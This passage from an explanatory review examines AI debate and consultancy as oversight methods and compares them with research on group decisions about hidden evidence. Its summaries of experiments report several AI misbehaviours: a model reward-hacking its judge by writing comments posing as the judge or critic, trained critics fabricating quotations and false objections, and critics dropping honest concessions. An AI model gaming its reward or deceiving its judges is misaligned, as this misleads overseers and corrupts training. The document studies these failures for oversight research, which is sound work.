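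Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78 per cent of AI debates and 80 per cent of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for people. Consultancy looked safe with GPT-4 partly because it was also bad at misleading people. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for dishonest human consultants.

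### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues soon got much better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The judge, again, couldn't see the story. Khan and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
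| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge with the full story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between judges who knew nothing of the story and those who had read all of it. People judged better than the models throughout. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports this difference, but cautions that its strongest AI judges were not much weaker than the debaters. Letting people question the debaters between rounds did not change how accurately they judged.

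Khan and colleagues' more important result is that, across 20 debaters of varying skill, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the truth than when they argued against it. With consultants, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness increased, because persuasive consultants became relatively better at defending wrong answers. The debate result is encouraging because debate is supposed to keep working as models improve.

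The result might also be partly due to the models' training in honesty. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They reduced this tendency by changing the prompts and choosing plausible wrong answers, but any that remained would have helped the judge. A model trained more to win, or less to be honest, might be harder to judge.

### What a verified quotation proves

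In Khan and colleagues' debates, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell which story was real. Some AI judges still believed unverified quotations.

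Khan and colleagues also tested debates limited to arguments or to quotations. AI judges were least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone. This fits the earlier finding that excerpts helped hurried readers but arguments didn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests that debate's success on these questions comes more from checked quotations than from argument. If so, the headline numbers are weaker evidence that debate exposes bad reasoning than they appear to be.

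A genuine quotation can still mislead. In one story used by Parrish and colleagues, a machine is carrying human captives through space. The right answer to a question about the machine's main concern is delivering the captives unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real passage in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would also want them undamaged, although the story never mentions bounty hunters.

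The opposing writer replied with another genuine passage, in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the captives. Verification had stopped the first writer from inventing evidence, but the judge learned what that writer had left out only because the opponent had read the same story. If each writer had read a different half, software could still have checked their quotations, but the judge might never have learned about the masters' plans.

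In a hidden profile, no second person can vouch for a private fact. Verifying quotations could partly make up for this, but only if whoever holds the fact wants to quote it. Verification works best when the answer depends on a particular sentence. Among the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26 per cent had a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debated questions about images before a judge who couldn't see them. Images have no exact wording for a judge to check, and the paper acknowledges that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the picture. It suggests giving the judge partial access to the image.

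### When the judge has the same material

Debaters can easily be useful when the text is hidden, since the judge starts with almost no information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets before AI judges of varying ability. For three sets, only the debaters could read an accompanying article. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had everything the debaters had.

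When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than unaided. But all of them, including the weakest, did best when they could read the article themselves. Debate is therefore most attractive when the source is too long, technical or sensitive to hand over.

Debate helped less when the judges and debaters had the same information. On the text questions, two judges of moderate ability best represented weak models overseeing stronger ones. Of these, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering unaided (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the image questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate made no significant difference.

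Debate beat ordinary consultancy on these questions, but open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, is a harder test. On questions with a hidden article, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88 per cent. Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the model, whether it was right or wrong, and were more accurate overall on these questions than judges in debates.

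However, judges were much more likely to reject the model's wrong answers after a debate than after open consultancy, though they also rejected more of its right answers. Someone who wants the best answer today might reasonably prefer the consultant, but anyone using the verdicts to train a model should worry more about rewarding its mistakes, which is a point in favour of debate.

### A critic and a judge who checks

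Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. In their protocol, a proposer answers a question and defends its answer. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why, and is not required to disagree. Each speaks twice, and then a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

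The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule behind example grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer, so they knew when the judge was wrong.

They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each kind of answer, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct and *R* is the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 41 per cent because its F1 is 82 per cent for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

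The table lists Elasky and colleagues' five pairings. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the judges' responses.

| Debaters, judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
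| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains were significant, but the last two differences were not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy, which accounts for the range of 7 to 16 points. In the three successful pairings, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers but only 4 to 7 for right ones, so the critic mainly helped catch mistakes. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems did not close the gap, which suggests that the critic did more than add text.

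#### What the critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has seen only the answer. It isn't enough for models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had practically no advantage over the judge. In the other three, judges who had read the critique classified answers about as well as the critic did, to within three points.

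The other condition is that the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example where this worked. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram with one root, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. For a tree with *n* nodes, the total is smallest when every other node connects directly to the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2*n* − 1.

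The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. With three nodes, the smallest total is five, but the program would accept a request for a total of three. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict without having to solve the whole problem.

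In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also correctly pointed out that the proposer's program failed when *n* was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but for *n* = 0 it relied on a special case that the program didn't contain, and it confidently rejected the objection. The judge had the decisive fact and could have confirmed it by reading the code.

This matters for hidden profiles, because getting a fact into the transcript isn't enough if the judge merely summarises what each side said. A private fact is also harder to check than a bug. The judge in the tree example had the problem and the program, but a judge who hears about a private document can check the claim only if someone provides the document or a verified extract.

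The evidence for the two conditions is only suggestive. Both held in three of the only five pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Nobody tested whether making the gpt-oss judge check its critic's claims would improve its verdicts. Stronger judges may simply be better at many things, including checking.

#### One objection or a longer debate

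Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time, with no measurable change in macro-F1. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also reports no significant difference when the number of rounds was reduced from three to one.

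These results don't mean that people should stop reading after one round. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had stopped after the first round or right after changing sides, before the opposing debater could answer the argument that had convinced them. Skilled human debaters may use later rounds better than the AI debaters did.

Later rounds could also matter more in a hidden profile, where each debater has different facts and may learn only from the other's opening which of its own to reveal. A critic with the same material as its opponent can state its best objection at once. These experiments can't test whether later rounds matter more in a hidden profile, because both debaters had the same material. The debaters also wrote ordinary prose instead of following the strict steps that the formal guarantees require. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues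 (2026) examine this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Training with debate

All these debates used models that had not been trained to debate, with only careful prompting and selection of arguments. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training may change what debaters reveal. A model that habitually discloses facts that hurt its case may stop after thousands of training debates that it lost by doing so.

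*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate QuALITY questions against copies of themselves. The table compares debate with ordinary consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers from consultants who don't respond to each other.

| Questions | Consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
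|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary consultancy came from having someone argue for each answer. Debate added only a further 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. The researchers also trained a model for single-turn debates, and judges were as accurate with those as with two-turn debates. So an opponent's evidence seems to have helped more than its replies.

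In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate improves the model trained with it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The model can learn to exploit any systematic mistakes the judge makes instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model submitted a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers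 used the known answers to measure progress but not to calculate rewards.

In ordinary training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding comments to its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90 per cent of its answers. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. The stability is probably more valuable than the higher peak, because someone without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

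#### What the critics learned

Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. Instructing them to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Any debater that volunteers private evidence against its own side has the same incentive to stop.

In preliminary runs with no length limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. A debater with several private facts would have the same difficulty. A limit long enough for debaters to reveal what they know may therefore also let them overwhelm the judge.

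When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, critics learned to make up quotations or falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and they did so routinely. The judge often accepted these falsehoods even though it could see both the problem and the solution. This resembles the gpt-oss judge's failure to check its critic, and it is a reason to have software verify quotations even when the judge has the source.

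The weakened judge stayed more reliable when the solver could rebut the critique, and final accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the stronger judge and no rebuttals. In preliminary tests, rebuttals had added nothing with the stronger judge. So one critique may be enough only when the judge can spot false objections, or only when the critic hasn't learned to make them.

Other experiments with trained or selected critics have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found that models solved more problems after debate training, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several arguments. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues struggled to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, even when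 they rewarded it for doing so. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge, so knowing the answer was not the main obstacle.

### Which relevant facts reached the judge

The experiments with hidden stories are good evidence that two debaters can pass on what they both know to a judge who doesn't know it. They don't test a hidden profile between debaters, because the side arguing for the right answer always had access to the evidence for it.

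None of these studies listed the relevant facts beforehand and counted how many reached the transcript. Their analyses of judging errors come closest. In Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debaters had missed evidence or an argument in 46 per cent of the errors, or about 7 per cent of all the human debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates, and the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly in 67 per cent of those, or about 8 per cent of all debates.

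Debaters probably missed important evidence more often than these figures show, because the figures leave out debates in which they missed it and the judge guessed correctly. But both debaters had the whole story, so most of these omissions were failures to recognise a useful passage or to choose it over a weaker one. In a hidden profile, an equally skilled debater could have no useful passage to quote.

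Judges also failed to use evidence they were given. In 38 per cent of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that its strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

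A rough calculation shows how much the results might depend on giving both debaters the same story. Suppose one passage settles the question, and an honest debater who has it quotes it 90 per cent of the time. The judge is right 90 per cent of the time after reading it and 50 per cent otherwise. If both debaters have the whole story, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 per cent, which is close to what Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found with human judges.

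If only one debater, chosen at random, has the passage, then half the time it goes to the dishonest debater, who keeps quiet about it. The judge's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 50, or 68 per cent. It would be lower still if the judge began with misleading shared facts. If those facts made the judge right only 20 per cent of the time without the passage, accuracy would be 83 per cent when both debaters had the whole story and about 52 per cent when only one had the passage.

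## Recording answers and evidence before discussion

When the decisive passage goes to the dishonest debater, the judge never hears of it. Requiring both debaters to hand over their evidence before arguing would prevent this. This is a form of pre-commitment, in which each participant records something before seeing what the others say. Participants can instead record an answer or a confidence level, and they can keep the record private, show it to a judge or announce it to everyone. These choices matter because a record that prevents one failure can leave another unchanged or even make it worse.

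Recording answers privately mainly protects against conformity. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, describe Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines, in which each participant answered after seven actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 40 per cent of the time, even though they privately knew the right answer. If they had written down their answers first, the experimenter would at least have had a record of what they saw. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* cites earlier evidence that groups also perform better when members report individually before talking.

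### Why independent answers are not enough

In the A/B example, all three members would privately record a vote for B. Their votes are independent in the sense that no member has influenced another, but all three have read the same misleading facts. Bang and Frith make a similar point about members of a political party, who will probably interpret news the same way whether or not they discuss it.

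Adding up the members' opinions counts each shared fact once per member. If the shared facts give A a lead of *s* over B, and member *i*'s private facts add *u*ᵢ to it, the opinions of *n* members add up to *ns* + Σ*u*ᵢ. The facts support a lead of *s* + Σ*u*ᵢ. In the A/B example, *s* is −6 and each *u*ᵢ is +4, so each member puts A two points behind. The three opinions add up to −6, but the right total is +6.

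Adding members can make this worse if they bring no new evidence, because each new opinion counts the shared facts again. If the same twelve private facts are spread evenly over a larger group, the right total stays at +6, but the sum of opinions falls to −24 with six members and −60 with twelve.

Recording confidence helps when one member has much better evidence than the others. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* explains the best way to combine confidences if they are accurate and independent. The vote of a person who is right with probability *c* gets a weight of log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). If one student is 76 per cent sure that a suspect is innocent and two others are each 51 per cent sure of guilt, the first student's vote has a weight of 1.15 and the other two have weights of 0.04 each. The group acquits with 75 per cent confidence, although a simple majority vote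 would convict.

But these weights are also added together, so shared evidence causes the same problem. The paper gives the example of several radiologists reading one X-ray, whose combined opinions might be worth no more than one. In the A/B example, suppose each point of A's lead is worth 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Each member is then 60 per cent sure of B, and the weighted vote gives B a probability of 77 per cent, although all the facts together would justify being 77 per cent sure of A.

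### Estimating the overlap

Someone who knew *s* could subtract the extra copies. Two methods try to work around not knowing *s* by asking people to predict what others will say.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia because they have heard of the city. According to PsyPost, almost everyone expected others to say yes, but significantly fewer people actually did. Suppose 60 per cent say yes and people on average predict 85 per cent. "No" then gets 40 per cent instead of the predicted 15, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who know the correct answer can also foresee the common mistake, whereas people who make the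 mistake don't expect much disagreement.

Prelec and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions about voters, this rule finds the best answer, while choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. They tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. MIT News reports that it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than a basic confidence-weighted vote.

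The rule can't help the group in the A/B example because nobody votes for A, and an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted. The rule needs at least a few people whose private facts have led them to the right answer, and a group with a hidden profile may have no such people.

Numerical estimates preserve more information than votes. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. If the two differ, the person must have some private information, and the method uses the difference to separate private from shared information. A simplified version for the A/B example takes the members' average opinion *x* and average prediction *z*, and calculates

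*nx* − (*n* − 1)*z*.

Suppose the members know which facts are shared but don't know which option the others' private facts favor. They will predict that the others put A at −6. Their own opinions average −2, so the formula gives 3 × (−2) − 2 × (−6) = +6, the right total. The formula works even though all three members prefer B, because their opinions are less negative than the shared facts alone would justify.

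This depends on members knowing roughly what the others know. In a standard hidden profile, nobody tells them that their information differs, so they may well predict that everyone else also rates A at −2. The formula then gives A −2, and the group chooses B. A scores higher than B only if the average prediction is below −3.

Someone running AI agents may be able to avoid the problem of prediction. If they know which documents all the agents have in common, they could give only those documents to a fresh copy of the model and use its opinion as an estimate of *s*. But the correction would still assume that the effects of separate facts add together, which isn't true of the river and the dam in the evacuation scenario.

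### When people announce their preferences

People often begin a meeting by saying which option they prefer. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested how this affects decisions in hidden-profile tasks. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, describes one task in which participants acted as members of an airline's hiring committee and chose one of four pilots. They started with partial information and later received all of it.

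In the first three of the four experiments, some participants also received invented information about the other members' preferences. These participants were less likely to find the best candidate than those who knew nothing about the preferences. They also paid less attention to the new facts, which accounted for the difference in their decisions. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* that a memory test supported this explanation.

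Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations: that participants were defending their own position and that they had too much to read. Learning the others' preferences did harm even when one of them favoured the right candidate. This counts against a protocol that relies on an announced disagreement to make everyone examine the evidence more closely. The fourth experiment, in which 60 groups of three students talked face to face, showed the same effect.

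Keeping an answer private avoids this loss of attention, but recording it may still do harm. In Faulmüller and colleagues' study, people who chose a candidate after reading one list did much worse than people who read all three lists before choosing. Bang and Frith also warn of "defensive bolstering", in which people who feel bound by an earlier commitment spend their time justifying it. It therefore seems better to collect the evidence before asking anyone for an answer. An organiser who needs a first answer for measurement should at least keep it private.

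### When people see one another's estimates

Seeing other people's answers can make a group less informative, even without discussion or stated reasons. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in groups of 12 made five estimates of each of six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between attempts they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree.

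Seeing other estimates made the students' answers converge but did not significantly improve the group's average. The correct answer also ended up about one place closer to the edge of the group's 12 ordered estimates. The students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues warn that someone seeking advice from such a group could take its agreement as a sign of accuracy.

In a reply, Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that individual estimates had improved. The original researchers accepted this in Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues' *Reply to Farrell* (2011), but argued that it was compatible with their result. They used an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

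average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity.

All three terms use squared distances, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the truth is 12 and three people estimate 6, 9 and 15. Their average is 10, so the group's error is 4, diversity is 14 and the average individual error is 18. If they then move to 9, 10 and 11, the group's average and error stay the same, but diversity falls to 0.7 and the average individual error to 4.7. The estimates are now closer to the truth on average, but their range no longer includes it.

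Both sides of this exchange seem right, but for different users. Someone who has to act on their own estimate benefits from seeing the other estimates. A judge who wants to combine the estimates, or to know how uncertain they are, should collect them before discussion.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether influence helps or harms a group depends jointly on how centralised its network is and how its members' first estimates are distributed. First estimates can also be useful after people have influenced one another, because they show who changed their estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate.

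### Putting the evidence on record

In two established procedures for human groups, members record their views privately and also exchange information. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously in writing. A coordinator sends them a summary, and they revise their answers over several rounds. In the nominal group technique, members write down their ideas in silence, then take turns reading them out while someone adds them to a shared list. After discussing the list, members privately vote on or rank the options.

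Neither method necessarily solves a hidden profile. A Delphi exercise that circulates only numbers closely resembles Lorenz and colleagues' experiment. Circulating reasons can bring out private facts, but a summary can omit a fact that only one expert mentioned. The nominal group technique is better at preserving such facts because each person gets a turn and each item stays on the list. It also records each item only once, so shared facts don't appear on the list repeatedly.

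What the organiser asks people to write may matter more than the procedure. In the A/B example, every member prefers B. If they are asked to list the facts that support their answer, all three will list A's defects and B's merits. Those are the six shared facts, so the written record will contain no private evidence. If they are asked to list everything they know about both candidates, the record will contain all eighteen facts.

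A partial list may not be enough. If each member writes down five of their ten facts at random, about six of the twelve private facts will appear. A and B will then look equally good to someone who already knows the shared facts. An AI agent has less reason than a person to shorten its list, if the protocol gives it enough space. On HiddenBench, forcing agents to disclose their facts in the first round nearly solved the tasks.

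People may still give too little weight to a complete list of evidence. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which two people each discovered relevant information and could share it before making private decisions. People responded substantially less to their partner's discoveries than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This happened whether they had to learn their partner's information through discussion, received it perfectly from the experimenter, or even saw it themselves.

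A fuller list can partly make up for this discounting. In the A/B example, a member starts with A two points behind and then reads eight private facts from the others, each worth one point to A. If the member gives each fact a weight *w*, A's lead becomes −2 + 8*w*, which is positive when *w* is more than a quarter. If the list had only four of those facts, *w* would have to be more than a half.

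### Judges who record a belief before the debate

Recording a judge's answer before a debate makes it possible to measure what the debate changed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded such answers from 507 people. Its 100 pairs of true and false statements covered ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

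Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone had built a supersonic aircraft. About half began with the right one. They then chose one of two specific statements and gave their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The debaters had no private sources and didn't know what the participants believed.

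The table shows how often the human judges were right. Some judges discussed the debate afterwards, either with other people or with two AI judges. The voting figures are for groups of three that the researchers assembled from judges who had read the same debate.

| Procedure | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
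| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The improvement after debate alone was significant (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and four moved the other way. Consultancy changed more judges' minds, 34 out of 80, but 18 of them moved from the right statement to the wrong one. It also raised confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 points out of 100.

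Judges in debates finished only about nine points ahead of judges in consultancies, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The debate judges had also started ten points behind, so they had more room to improve. The best evidence for debate here is therefore the direction in which judges changed their minds, which the researchers could see only because they had recorded the judges' first answers.

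However, every judge recorded an answer before discussion, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made some of them more stubborn, as the research on human groups suggests it might.

#### The gain from debate and the gain from voting

After the debate, 19.9 per cent of the 216 people in the assembled groups had moved from wrong to right and 6.9 per cent from right to wrong, so individual accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. The accuracy of the groups' majority votes rose by 19.4 points. The debate accounts for about two-thirds of that gain and the vote for the rest.

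A vote exaggerates whichever tendency the voters already have. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That is about 43 per cent when *p* = 0.45, slightly worse than a single judge, and about 62 per cent when *p* = 0.58, which is better than a single judge. These results are close to the groups' actual scores before and after the debate. In a hidden profile, a vote taken before anyone has revealed private facts would exaggerate the original mistake.

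Weighting the votes by confidence added 2.8 points after the debate. Consistent with this, 61.3 per cent of the human judges across the debate and discussion experiments were right after the debate, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. Confidence was therefore somewhat useful, but keeping only the most confident judges would have meant discarding most of the answers.

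Talking to other people after the debate made no difference to judges' accuracy and raised their confidence by about five points. The judges had all read the same debate, so they had few new facts to offer one another. If each had read different evidence, they would have had more to share in discussion, and a vote alone would have left that evidence unshared.

#### AI judges and forced agreement

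AI judges usually knew the right answers already, so the researchers instructed about half of them to hold a false general belief. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 50. Claude judges with a true belief became slightly more accurate, and those with a false belief became less accurate. A debate with good arguments on both sides can apparently give these judges more reasons for what they already think.

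Some smaller models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Without any assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Recording a judge's prior answer doesn't prevent this, but judging each debate in both orders would at least reveal it.

The researchers then formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4:

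| How the panel decided | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Discussion without required agreement | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion with required agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Neither form of voting significantly improved accuracy, but forced agreement significantly reduced it, by five points. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. The scoring could account for much of the overall fall, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1 per cent of the total.

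Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority. When agreement was optional, 25.1 per cent of minority judges switched, compared with 8.2 per cent of majority judges. When agreement was compulsory, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. This looks like conformity, because minority judges were under more pressure to switch whether or not they were right.

In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer more often than those with the false belief adopted it. In panels that mixed different models and gave each judge a different persona, the pattern reversed:

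| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Variety had a clear effect only in panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped. They also didn't test voting with varied panels, so it's unclear whether such panels should discuss their answers or simply vote.

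Confidence was a poor guide to which AI judge to trust. Judges with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly, because their confidence followed their initial belief. Shared facts could have the same effect on a judge in a hidden profile. A confidence-weighted vote would then give the least weight to the judges who answered correctly despite those facts.

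### Which record prevents which failure

Each kind of record deals with a different part of the problem:

| Recorded before discussion | Failure it can reduce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Conformity | Everyone chooses the decoy independently |
| Private estimates and predictions of others' estimates | Counting shared facts repeatedly | People misjudge what others know |
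| A full list of evidence, open to all | Private facts going unsaid | Readers misread or undervalue the facts |
| A judge's answer before the debate | Giving debate credit for what the judge already knew | The judge clings to that answer |

The table leaves out announced answers because they gave no protection in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments and drew attention away from the evidence. They can still help when a participant has to explain what is wrong with an answer that everyone can check, as the critic did in Elasky and colleagues' programming debates. Almost all the benefit there came from the critic's opening message.

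In a judged debate with private evidence, the most important record is each debater's list of evidence. A debater that already knows its side when it writes the list has a reason to leave out whatever helps the other side. If the debaters have to file their lists before they learn which answer they will defend, they can't yet tell which facts will hurt them. In the A/B example, the judge would then see all eighteen facts even if the advocate for B held half of A's private merits. A model trained on many such debates might learn to list as little as possible in case a fact later counts against it, so someone would still need to compare the lists with the debaters' sources and penalise omissions.

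## Dissent, assigned expertise and directed questions

If participants haven't listed all their evidence beforehand, the missing private facts have to emerge during the discussion. Disagreement, knowledge of who holds which facts, and targeted questions can help draw them out.

### Disagreement when nobody is right

In 1985, Stasser and Titus's conflict groups did no better than groups whose members mostly agreed, possibly because there was too little real disagreement. The researchers had varied what members read, hoping to shape their preferences, but the preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of the 57 groups. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having students choose individually first, then forming groups based on those choices.

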